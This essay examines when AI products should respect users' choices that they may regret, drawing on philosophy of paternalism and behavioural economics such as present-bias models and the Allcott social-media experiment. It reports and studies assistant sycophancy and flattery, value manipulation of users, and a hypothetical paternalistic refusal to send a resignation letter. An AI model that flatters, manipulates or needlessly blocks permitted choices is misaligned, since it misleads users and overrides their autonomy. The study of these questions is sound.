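# Autonomy and user satisfaction in AI products: when to let people make choices they may regret

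## The question and the terms it needs

AI products such as chatbots and writing assistants give people much of what they ask for, and people sometimes ask for things they later regret. The companies that build these products therefore have to decide how far to follow a user's wishes when doing so may turn out badly for the user. Doctors, lawmakers and parents have long faced similar decisions. An AI company's policy, however, applies to a very large number of people at once. The company also records how they react and can use those reactions to train the next version, so the policy affects what the product later becomes.

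Three people each ask an AI product for something they may regret. A man who has to get up at six tells a companion chatbot (one that keeps up a human-like relationship with its user over many sessions) at one in the morning that he wants to talk for another hour. A woman about to put her savings into a restaurant pastes her business plan into a chatbot and asks for praise and no criticism. An office worker dictates a furious resignation letter twenty minutes after an argument with his manager and tells an assistant with access to his email to send it now.

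The makers of a product could aim to give these people what they choose, what pleases them, or what they endorse on reflection. Their choices are plain, since they have just typed them. User satisfaction is how pleased a person is with a product when asked or observed, usually at once or soon after use, and all three users would probably be satisfied with an assistant that complied. A reflective preference is what a person wants when informed, calm and thinking about their life over time, and it may differ from both their choice and their satisfaction. The man may regret the extra hour when his alarm rings. The woman may wish, with the restaurant failing, that someone had told her the rent was too high for the takings. But the man may instead have been lonely and count the conversation as the best hour of his week, and the letter may get the office worker out of a job he should have left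 years ago.

A harmful-in-hindsight option is one that a person wants when choosing it but later judges to have been bad for them. Nobody can be sure at the time of the request whether the person will come to judge the option this way.

Companies can observe engagement far more easily than reflection. Engagement is measured use of a product, such as session length, messages sent and days returned. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent than about whether people leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also wrote that it tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence of usefulness. Companies still have commercial reasons to pursue engagement, even when it conflicts with reducing sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user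 at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Platformer reported that engagement fell when OpenAI made its model less sycophantic in 2025, and that the company spent much of the second half of the year working out how to raise it again without bringing the old problems back.

### How developers train an assistant

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the text in a very large collection, which teaches it language and many facts but gives it little disposition to be helpful. They then fine-tune it into an assistant. In the common method, outlined in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), they train a preference model on human comparisons to predict which answer people prefer, and use its score as the reward in training the assistant. Many developers now add synthetic examples generated from written principles. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic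 has its model Claude critique and revise its own responses against a document the company calls a constitution, so that training does not rely on human feedback alone. Human feedback is still central, though, and most of the data capture short-term preferences. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training on human feedback is effective for teaching a model beneficial behaviour, but optimising too hard for human approval can make the model deceptive or sycophantic.

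Some direct evidence suggests that satisfied users may not have been well served. Sharma and colleagues, a team of four that included two people at Anthropic, classified more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They looked for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or value-laden decisions to the assistant. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of either drew a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The share was well below average where the transcript showed that users had then acted against their own values, often because they already regretted it. It stayed above average where users had come to believe something false, which suggests that they had not noticed. However, the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people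 would have rated a more careful answer.

### Autonomy

Autonomy is a person's standing and ability to run their own life by their own values, including the freedom to choose badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports that philosophers' accounts of autonomy usually include conditions of competency and authenticity. Competency covers rational thought, self-control and freedom from debilitating illness or systematic self-deception. Authenticity requires that the desires a person acts on are in some sense their own. In Harry Frankfurt's influential version, a person must not only have a desire but also wholeheartedly want it to move them to act. The man at one in the morning plainly wants to go on talking, but on Frankfurt's account it also matters whether he wants to be moved by that desire.

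Critics answer that reflection on a desire is not automatically more authentic than the desire itself. Manipulation can distort reflection as easily as impulse, and people's reflective judgements are often rationalisations. If each judgement needs a further judgement to confirm it, the checking never ends. So the man's remorse over breakfast is evidence about what he values, but it is not conclusive, because he may only be tired.

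The standard for autonomy should not be so high that hardly anyone meets it. Philosophers separate ideal autonomy, which few people if any attain, from basic autonomy, the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself. Most adults have basic autonomy, which protects them against unchecked interference by others. A person can also lack autonomy in one area of life. An addicted smoker, for example, may be autonomous in general but have no control over smoking.

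The definition of autonomy in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes agency, meaning the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Many philosophers would call this freedom instead. Including agency is useful for AI products because an assistant can reduce autonomy by limiting what people can do as well as by distorting what they believe. Flattery about the restaurant plan distorts the beliefs the woman acts on, though she is still free to act. When an assistant refuses to send the letter, the office worker loses a means of acting on beliefs that the refusal hasn't changed.

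Some developers make similar distinctions in their guidance. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists a user's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing as separate considerations for Claude, and denies that helpfulness means "pleasing the user". Under this guidance, if a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude should voice its concern and then attempt the fix as asked. Claude should also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Respecting the user's choice and caring about their long-term flourishing are easy to combine when fixing a bug, but they may conflict in the case of the resignation letter, and the guidance then calls for balancing them.

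### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and it is done only because whoever does it believes it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. An assistant meets all three if it refuses to send the letter because its makers want to protect the office worker from his own choice. If the company blocks such letters only because it fears a lawsuit, the refusal is not paternalism, even if it annoys him just as much.

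Milder measures are harder to classify. Since August 2025, OpenAI has shown people in long ChatGPT sessions a message asking whether this is a good time for a break, with a button to keep chatting. This seems to interfere little with liberty. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly, to include both interference with a person's decision-making and acts that are indifferent to the person's values or preferences. Under that definition, a reminder that keeps appearing after the user has asked for it to stop might count as paternalism.

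Honest criticism of the restaurant plan does not interfere with the woman, because she can ignore it. But the encyclopedia counts withholding information that a person has a right to have as a clear case of interference. An assistant that hid the plan's faults to protect her mood could therefore come closer to paternalism than one that pointed them out. Her request for only praise may amount to consent, though it is doubtful that anyone can consent to the concealment of a fault they do not suspect.

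Soft paternalism interferes only when a choice is uninformed or not fully voluntary. The test in *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) is whether the person chose the act "in a substantially voluntary way". In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go on if he does. Hard paternalism allows interference even when the choice is informed and voluntary, so a hard paternalist may sometimes stop him even if he knows about the damage. In the case of the letter, a soft paternalist could have the assistant ask whether the office worker realises that he will lose his annual bonus by leaving this month. If he does, and is calm enough to mean it, the soft paternalist would let the letter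 go out.

### Four sources of regret

People may regret a choice because they made a mistake, lacked information, had bad luck after choosing well, or later changed their values. Regret therefore does not show that the choice was bad or that anyone should have prevented it.

A product's makers have the clearest reason to act when a user is missing information. The office worker does not know about the bonus, and the woman does not know that the rent is out of proportion. The assistant can tell them in a sentence without removing any option. The reason to act is stronger when the assistant itself caused the false belief, for example by sycophantically calling a weak plan excellent.

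A person makes a mistake in choosing when they have the facts but still choose badly by their own standards. Anger and tiredness cause such mistakes. So does present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to what happens now, which leads people to abandon earlier plans in the moment. Sharma and colleagues found cases close to that of the letter. Users sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, then came back to say things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". In 0.018% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, the researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values after delegating to Claude. They think such figures are probably a lower bound, since people may regret a message without returning to say so.

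Mistakes of this sort give a reason to act, but a weaker one than missing information does, because from outside a mistake looks much like an unusual preference. The encyclopedia's entry on paternalism uses seatbelts to illustrate the difference. Someone who values safety over convenience but leaves the belt off is acting against their own goal. If they care more about the wind in their hair than about safety, the choice fits their values, and overruling it means claiming that those values are mistaken. The assistant usually cannot tell which kind of person it is dealing with, and that is a reason to prefer a question or a short pause to a refusal.

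Regret caused by bad luck gives an assistant no reason to intervene. Suppose the woman's plan was good and the odds were fair, but then the city dug up the street outside for a year. She may well regret the restaurant, but an adviser who knew everything knowable at the time would have told her to go ahead. If developers treated her regret as proof of an error and trained the assistant to discourage similar plans, they would make later users worse off. A bad decision can also turn out well by luck, as when a letter sent in a blind rage leads to a better job.

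People who regret a choice because their values have changed were usually still entitled to make it. The office worker prized his independence at twenty-eight and would like a pension at forty-five, but his later preference doesn't override his earlier right to decide how to live. The exception is when the assistant helped produce the values that the person later disowns. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who understands what a local forest is worth, but whose conversations with an assistant pressure them, without their noticing, into putting economic needs first. If that person later regrets putting those needs first, they are objecting to manipulation, and the assistant's makers have strong reason to respond.

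### Harm to the chooser, and who counts as one

The question concerns harm that falls mainly on the person who chooses. When a request threatens other people, the case for refusing it rests on protecting them and needs no theory of paternalism. Few choices affect only the chooser. The restaurant may also be using up a husband's savings, and the office worker's colleagues will have to cover his shifts. But in these cases the chooser bears most of the loss and is the one who would regret the choice.

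Different rules apply to children because they do not yet have the capacities that basic autonomy requires. Mill thought that anyone who interferes with an adult of sound mind has to justify it, but that with a child the burden of proof is on whoever objects.

People in acute crisis, such as those who are suicidal or psychotic, may be unable to weigh a choice. This is usually temporary, but in the meantime they may suffer a loss that can't be undone. One argument in the literature on paternalism is that we would all agree in advance to a short intervention to find out whether we were depressed, because we know we are subject to depression. Sharma and colleagues, who are otherwise concerned with keeping people in charge of their own decisions, accept that immediate safety comes first here, because an assistant that put empowerment ahead of it could delay help. They found signs of severe vulnerability,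 a category that includes acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI data indicating that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people a week, show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania.

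## How people come to choose what they later regret

People often plan one thing and do another when the moment comes. Someone who has to get up at six may decide at lunch to put their phone away by midnight, yet still be talking to a companion chatbot at one. Economists often attribute these reversals to present bias. Psychologists also point to heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but fail in predictable ways.

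### Present bias

In the standard economic model, people discount the future at a constant rate, so each extra day of delay lowers the weight of a reward or cost by the same proportion. Someone with these preferences may be very impatient but never reverses a plan merely because time has passed. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), give an everyday case the model does not fit. Asked in February to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. On the morning of 1 April, most would put the work off until the 15th.

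Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), described this tendency with a formula that adds one number to the standard model:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is how good or bad today is for the person, u₁ is the same for tomorrow, and so on. The number δ measures ordinary patience, as in the standard model. The number β, which lies between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of every day after today. If β is 1, the formula is the standard model, and if it is lower, the person has present bias. Laibson called this "quasi-hyperbolic" discounting because it imitates the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and people. Those curves fall steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. Other economists divide the person into two selves. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022),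 for example, describes an impulsive self and a forward-looking one.

An invented example shows how the reversal happens. Let β be 0.6 and δ be 1, so that there is no other discounting. Another hour of chat would give the man pleasure worth 10 tonight and tiredness worth −14 tomorrow. At one in the morning he values the hour at 10 − (0.6 × 14) = 1.6, so he goes on talking. If he had considered the same hour the day before, both the pleasure and the tiredness would have been in the future, so β would have reduced both. He would have valued the hour at 0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4 and chosen to stop.

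Present bias does not always lead to a reversal. The man goes on talking only if 10 is more than 14β, so he stops if β is above 10/14, or about 0.71. Someone with a β of 0.75 is also present-biased but would go to bed. A large enough loss tomorrow would stop even the man with a β of 0.6. If the loss were 20, he would value the extra hour at 10 − 12 = −2. At that β, he reverses his earlier preference only when the loss is between 10 and about 16.7. The model therefore fits moderate, repeated regrets, such as lost sleep, better than disasters the person can see coming.

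A more enjoyable product can make these reversals more common even though each hour is better. If the chatbot's makers improved the conversation so that the hour was worth 12, the later loss would still be greater, but only people with a β above about 0.86 would stop.

### Naive and sophisticated users

O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish people by whether they foresee their own reversals. Naive people expect to carry out today's plans tomorrow despite their present bias, while sophisticated people have the same bias and know it. At lunch, a naive person is sure he will stop talking to a chatbot at midnight, so he does nothing about it. A sophisticated person expects to be talking at one, and he may look for a commitment device, a restriction people place in advance on their own later choices. Real people seem to be a mixture. Some join savings clubs that lock up their money until Christmas,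 which would make no sense if they trusted themselves to save. Many also repeatedly predict that they will have the willpower to quit smoking tomorrow.

Foresight helps when the unpleasant part of a choice comes first. The woman with the restaurant plan may know that she needs honest criticism and keep putting it off. Suppose reading it would hurt by 5, and each day of delay adds 1 to the later harm because she keeps spending money on the plan. With a β of 0.6, reading the criticism tomorrow feels like 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, which is less than 5. If she is naive, she asks for praise today and intends to hear the criticism tomorrow. She makes the same calculation each day, and may still not have heard the criticism when she signs the lease. If she is sophisticated, she realises that she will keep delaying. She might accept a delay of three days, which feels like 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, but not one of four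 days, which feels like 5.4.

When the pleasure comes first, foresight can make things worse. Suppose a chatbot's free plan includes one long voice conversation a week, and the man's enjoyment of it would be 4 on Thursday, 6 on Friday and 9 on Saturday, when he is rested. Without present bias, he would wait for Saturday. With a β of 0.6, Saturday's conversation feels like only 5.4 on Friday, so he would take Friday's 6. If he is naive, he waits on Thursday because he expects to hold out until Saturday, then gives in on Friday. If he is sophisticated, he knows on Thursday that he would give in on Friday, so he compares 4 now with 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 and has the conversation on Thursday, when he enjoys it least.

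O'Donoghue and Rabin show that such unwinding can badly harm sophisticated people even when their present bias is very small. So a product that shows a user how often he breaks his plans may not help him much. Unless he also has some way of holding himself to them, he may conclude there is no point in trying.

### Heuristics in a conversation

A person can also choose badly by misjudging the options. Four heuristics or habits of judgement matter especially in conversations with an assistant. The classic experiments on them did not involve chatbots, so we can only infer how strong they are in a chat.

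People tend to accept defaults, meaning whatever happens if they do nothing. Madrian and Shea, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Participation rose sharply. Many new employees also kept the contribution rate and fund the company had picked, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination.

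An assistant's makers set defaults throughout a conversation. If the assistant shows an office worker a finished resignation letter with a button to send it, sending takes one tap. If it saves the letter as a draft, he has to come back and send it, perhaps the next morning. A chatbot that ends every reply with a question makes another message the natural next step. Accepting a default can still be sensible. Sunstein points out in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people sometimes prefer not to choose, and that there is a case for respecting that preference too.

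People also choose as if their current feelings will last. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, cite a finding by Busse and colleagues that people are more likely to buy a convertible on a sunny day. They ask whether these buyers expect more sunshine or fail to think about how often they will drive with the roof down.

The same question arises when the office worker dictates his letter twenty minutes after the argument. He may believe he will be just as angry next week, or he may know he will calm down but write as if he didn't know. If he knows, telling him he may feel differently tomorrow will add little, and asking how he plans to pay next month's rent might be more useful.

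A third shortcut is to trust statements that are easy to take in. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against the background. People were somewhat more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read.

The shortcut often works with people, because someone who speaks clearly and confidently about restaurant leases has usually dealt with a few. Language models can write fluently whether or not they are right, so their fluency is much weaker evidence. The woman may accept a confident, well-organised estimate of her takings that she would have questioned from a hesitant friend. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings when they had come to believe something false. This fits the explanation, but their data cannot show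 that fluency was the cause.

People mispredict how they will feel later. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked university teachers how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure, then compared their predictions with reports from people who had already been through the decision. Those predicting expected the result to affect their happiness for much longer than it seemed to.

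The woman who asks only for praise may likewise overestimate how long criticism would hurt. The office worker may expect months of relief from a letter that pleases him for an afternoon. But people can also overestimate how much they will regret something. The man may dread tomorrow's tiredness and then get through the day easily. An assistant that constantly warned users of regret could therefore put them off choices they would have been content with.

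### How much social media use self-control problems explain

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much time people spend on their phones beyond what they would have chosen in advance. They ran an experiment between March and July 2020 with about 2,000 American adults recruited through ads on Facebook and Instagram. The participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, all of which the economists count as "social media". Use of the six averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

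The economists offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The payments tested whether use was habitual, since people who had formed no habit should return to their old level as soon as the money stopped. The paid group cut its use of the apps by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Its use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

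In a separate random draw, the economists gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. The tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. They took this as evidence of self-control problems, because people who always carry out their plans don't need a limit.

To turn these results into an overall estimate, Allcott and colleagues used a model of temptation that makes similar predictions to Laibson's but does not contain β. They assumed that an hour of use seems worth more to people at the moment of choosing than it did in advance, and estimated the difference in dollars. A price of $2.50 an hour had reduced daily use by 56 minutes, so reducing it by an hour would take a price of about $2.68. The limits had reduced use by about 24 minutes a day, or 0.4 of an hour, in the first three weeks. Multiplying the two gives about $1.09, the hourly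 charge that would have brought people's use down to the level they would have chosen beforehand.

Habit then increases the effect. In the model, an extra minute of use a day during one three-week period adds about a third of a minute a day in the next, so using the apps more than planned makes people want to use them more later. With habit included, the economists estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a fall of 31%, if they had no self-control problems. Without habit, the reduction would be about half as large.

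Roughly half of the 31% comes from an effect that the economists measured directly, and the rest depends on how they modelled habit. Their model predicts that the effect of the limits should grow as old habits fade, but the measured effect shrank slightly during the experiment. The economists suggest that people may have gradually lost the motivation to use the limits. But most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave larger estimates, and so did adjusting the sample to look more like the US adult population.

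Participants were mostly aware of the problem. Those with neither the payment nor the limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about six minutes a day, or 4%, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. In the model, this means they underestimated temptation by about a quarter. Participants also predicted quite accurately that a period of lower use would reduce their later use, yet hardly any of them cut down in advance to make the paid weeks easier. The economists conclude that people know about habit but choose as if they were not paying attention to it. This somewhat supports the idea that the office worker may know he will calm down and send the letter anyway.

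People varied widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said at the start that they did not want to change how much they used their phones.

Overuse does not mean that people would be better off without the product. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, and they think social media is still worth much more than that to its users overall. A strict limit for everyone would burden many people who have little or no problem with overuse.

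There are good reasons not to apply the 31% estimate for social media to chatbots. The experiment ended more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many people open an assistant to finish a task, such as fixing a spreadsheet formula, and close it when they are done, so their use may involve much less temptation than scrolling. A companion chatbot may involve as much temptation as scrolling or more, since it answers the user personally and at any hour.

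Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment with chatbots. They would pay one randomly chosen group to chat less, let another set its own limits, and observe both for some weeks after the payments stopped. Existing studies of chatbot dependence look for impaired control and distress, not for how many minutes users spend beyond what they planned. The features that produced the extra minutes would also matter. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if users choosing in advance would prefer not to have it. Other features are simply engaging, and people who think ahead want more time with them. For example, a chatbot that better remembers what a user said last week might lead to longer conversations that the user would gladly have chosen in advance.

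### When a reversed plan is a reasonable change of mind

One objection to explaining reversals by present bias is that people may have good reasons to abandon a plan. What looks like a mistake may reflect an unusual preference, as with the unworn seatbelt, or new information that can justify the reversal. For example, the man may have begun talking about his father's death for the first time by one in the morning, which he could not have planned for at lunch.

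Experiments give this objection some support. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) asked people to choose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, then asked them again over time. At least half of the participants were consistent, and the results cast doubt on present bias as the main source of the others' inconsistency. Casari and Dragone (2015) compared people's plans with what they later did. Many reversed their choices, but many also wanted to keep their options open, and neither the standard model nor hyperbolic discounting could account for their behaviour.

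The difficulty is partly logical, as a second invented example shows. On nine nights in ten, another hour of chat leaves the man better off by 1 unit. On the tenth, he hears late in the evening that his manager has called an early meeting, and the hour leaves him worse off by 20. The average value of the hour is (9 − 20) / 10 = −1.1, so if he has to set one rule in advance for every night, he resolves to stop at midnight. Each night he then finds out whether there is a meeting, and nine times in ten he rightly goes on talking. His records would show him breaking his resolution 90% of the time, though he has no present bias.

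Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, consider people who state a preference in advance and state it again after they may have learned something relevant. They study preferences with a single peak, where a person has one favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. They prove that learning alone can explain changes in these preferences unless the later ranking of some pair of options is the reverse of the earlier one every time. Such data are rare, so a company cannot conclude that its users have poor self-control just because they often chat for longer than they said they would.

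Better data could separate the two explanations. Strack and Taubinsky show that inconsistency can be identified where researchers can measure people's preferences in money. If the man only responds to new information, and his expectations are right on average, his midnight valuations of the extra hour should average, over many nights, the value he gave it in advance, which is −1.1 in the example. If they averaged well above zero, new information could not explain the gap.

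Participants in *Digital Addiction* underestimated their future use in survey after survey. Surprises alone probably don't explain this, since they should have lowered use about as often as they raised it. A user who asks for a limit he cannot easily lift probably expects to be tempted, because he would want to keep his options open if he expected to learn something useful later. But a user who doesn't foresee temptation wouldn't ask for a limit, so the absence of a request proves little.

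Some AI products already collect part of what such a study would need. In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that asks people what they intend to do at their computers and then compares the answer with what is on their screens. In a three-week trial with 22 people, a language model judged that participants were off task about 10% of the time with this assistant, compared with about 17% with only a simple reminder. But in these data, someone who stops writing a report to answer a friend's urgent message looks much like someone who drifts into watching videos. To tell them apart, the researchers would also have to ask participants what had come up and whether they would have allowed for it when they stated their intention.

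## Whose judgement should count

A man might plan at lunch to stop chatting with an AI by midnight, want to continue at one in the morning, and regret it at breakfast. Even if a company knew all this for certain, it would still have to decide which of these judgements its product should follow. Philosophers have long argued over a similar question in law, about when a state may overrule adults for their own good. Economists face a similar question when they try to judge whether a policy has made people better off.

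### Letting voluntary choices stand

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over adults against their will only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". He meant this to cover the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties. He also warned against mistaking this doctrine for indifference, and wanted people to take more trouble over one another's good, so long as they relied on persuasion. A friend who agreed with him could repeatedly tell the woman with the restaurant plan that the rent will ruin her, but could not hide her chequebook.

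One of Mill's reasons for this view was that people usually know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. This reason is weaker wherever research shows that people predictably misjudge a choice. He also wrote as if people had authority over their own lives, much as a country has over its territory. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), the American philosopher of law Feinberg preferred this second argument, on which adults have a right to be wrong, and evidence that they often are wrong does not remove that right. He later called sovereignty "an all or nothing concept". As *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains, he thought the state may not overrule a competent adult's voluntary choice about their own life, even when a little coercion would prevent a great harm.

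Much then depends on which choices are voluntary. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. A person makes a fully voluntary choice when they know all the relevant facts and are under no pressure or compulsion. Misinformation, excitement and alcohol all make a choice less voluntary. As a soft paternalist, Feinberg would let the state overrule a choice only if it is substantially nonvoluntary. Officials should ask "whether the choice really is his", not whether it is wise.

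Feinberg applies this standard to a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly insists that the drug is harmless, he isn't choosing the harm, and the state may refuse him. If he wants the drug because it will harm him, the request is so odd that the state may presume he is not in his right mind until there is evidence that he is. The hardest case is a patient who thinks the pleasure is worth the risk. If the risk is like that of smoking, Feinberg would let him have the drug. He would allow the state to keep reminding smokers of the dangers, and perhaps to tax cigarettes, but not to ban them.

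An impaired choice may also deserve protection from interference. Feinberg sees no reason to stop a drunk man from walking home along a safe road. By the same reasoning, a user's tiredness alone would not justify ending a harmless conversation at one in the morning.

### Overruling people who defeat their own ends

This standard protects fewer choices as more conditions count as making a choice nonvoluntary. Trout, in *A Restriction Maybe, But Is It Paternalism?* (2007), argues that ordinary cognitive biases should count. He considers an intervention justified when the person would have decided differently if fully informed and unbiased. Being fully informed includes knowing one's own biases, but only requires knowing what a person of normal intelligence could learn with reasonable effort.

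Trout's example is someone who buys a pastry every morning but also wants to retire with more money. He probably wishes he had the willpower to save. A rule that made him save would help him do something he wants, so Trout would not call it paternalism. But he also wants the pastry, and may be content to retire with slightly less. Anyone who treats saving as his real will has favoured one of his desires over the other. Since nearly everyone has biases like his, a government could use the argument to interfere with almost any choice.

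Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), gives up the search for a line between voluntary and involuntary choices. She notes that Feinberg's account treats many acts as involuntary that people would normally call voluntary. She also can't find a clear point at which a person becomes informed. Motorcyclists who ride without a helmet, for example, "sort of know" that they may be badly hurt. Conly would instead allow coercion whenever it does more good than harm, including the psychological burden on the people it restricts. She would ban cigarettes, make restaurants serve smaller portions and limit how much debt people can run up.

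She wants to stop people from defeating the goals they already have, not to give them new ones. If a man ignored a warning and was about to drink antifreeze because he thought it was a sports drink, she would grab his arm. She argues that most smokers likewise wish they had never started, and that neither education nor high prices have stopped enough of them.

The antifreeze drinker, however, has one false belief, and he would put the glass down if someone corrected it. A smoker may know the facts and want both a long life and cigarettes. To conclude that he is making a mistake, Conly has to decide how much weight he should give each, and people with the same goals can reasonably weigh them differently. Her argument is strongest where nearly everyone would agree on the weights after reflection, which may be true of smoking. It is weaker for late-night chat, which keeps some people from sleeping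 and gives others the only company they have.

### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, recommend nudges, such as reminders or new defaults, which steer people by changing how options are presented while leaving them all open. They say nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein likens a nudge to a GPS device, which suggests a route to wherever the driver wants to go, but which the driver can ignore, perhaps for a good reason. He adds that every website has some design, so its makers will influence people whether or not they mean to.

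Conly thinks nudges combine the faults of coercing people and leaving them alone. Many nudges work through people's biases, so they don't respect people's reasoning, but they still leave people free to go on smoking. Sunstein accepts some mandates, such as seatbelt laws, where the evidence is very strong.

The GPS comparison works when the person's goal is settled. The woman wants her restaurant to survive, so a warning about the rent makes her better off by her own standards. The man wants one thing at lunch and another at one in the morning. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003), Sunstein and Thaler described inferior decisions as ones that people would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of self-control. But saying that the man lacks self-control assumes that his plan at lunch was the right one.

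Sunstein conceded in *"Better off, as judged by themselves"* (2018) that people would sometimes be content with the results of any of several nudges, or would form their preferences because of the nudge. In such cases, asking whether people are better off by their own judgement doesn't tell a designer which nudge to choose.

#### Welfare from choices alone

Many economists treat the preferences people state in advance as their true ones. In the model of present bias, this means setting β to 1 when judging how well off someone is, so that the present gets no extra weight. O'Donoghue and Rabin did this when they worked out how badly present bias can harm people. The assumption is plausible where the later choice is a lapse, but someone planning ahead may forget how much a good conversation is worth.

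In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid favouring one judgement over another. They describe each choice by the options available and the conditions in which the person chose, such as the time of day or the default. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions.

In the earlier example, the man gets pleasure worth 10 from an extra hour tonight and has a β of 0.6. If the hour will cost him 8 tomorrow, he would choose it both in advance and at the time, so it makes him better off. If it will cost him 20, he would reject it both times, so stopping is better. At a cost of 14, he would reject it in advance but choose it at the time, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not rank the two options. The same is true of any cost between 10 and about 16.7, the range where he reverses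 his plan, and these are the cases that a product's makers would most like to settle.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to discard choices people made while misunderstanding their options, if there is independent evidence of the misunderstanding. This would help with the resignation letter, since the office worker doesn't know he will lose his bonus, but not with the extra hour, because the man understands both options well at lunch and at night.

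#### The missing inner chooser

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to the idea of correcting people's choices to find their true preferences. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they argue that behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and assume that removing the faults would reveal what the agent wants.

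Their argument uses a cafeteria where customers tend to take cake if it comes first in the display and fruit if the fruit comes first. Even a customer with complete information, full attention and perfect self-control might prefer whichever he sees first. He would have made no error in reasoning, so there is nothing to correct and no reason to think that one of his two preferences is the true one.

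Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review psychological research showing that people's preferences depend partly on how a question is put. People are more likely to prefer a medical treatment when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, though the odds are identical. Their preferences also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. An assistant that asks a user what he really wants may therefore help form his answer.

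This objection still allows some correction. The office worker is wrong about his bonus whether or not he has a true inner preference, and learning the truth can make him better off by his own standards. But when two of a user's wishes conflict and neither rests on a false belief, a company cannot claim that it is only uncovering what the user wants. Sugden's own answer, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is to give people the opportunity to act on whatever preferences they turn out to have, which in practice is close to Mill's position.

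### Regret as a standard

One way to settle a conflict between people's earlier and later wishes is to ask them after they have lived with the results. A man who stayed up an extra hour knows by breakfast what the hour was like and how tired it has left him. Companies can also ask many users and could train assistants on the answers, though later judgements have faults too.

People find it hard to ignore what they have since learned, a tendency called hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war and estimate how likely each possible outcome had been. Those told which outcome had supposedly occurred rated it more likely than those who weren't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. If the restaurant fails, the woman may come to believe that the warning signs were obvious.

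Outcome bias is the related habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked students to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a patient with a heart condition. All of them read the same odds. They rated the decision higher when the patient lived than when he died, although the doctor could not have known which would happen.

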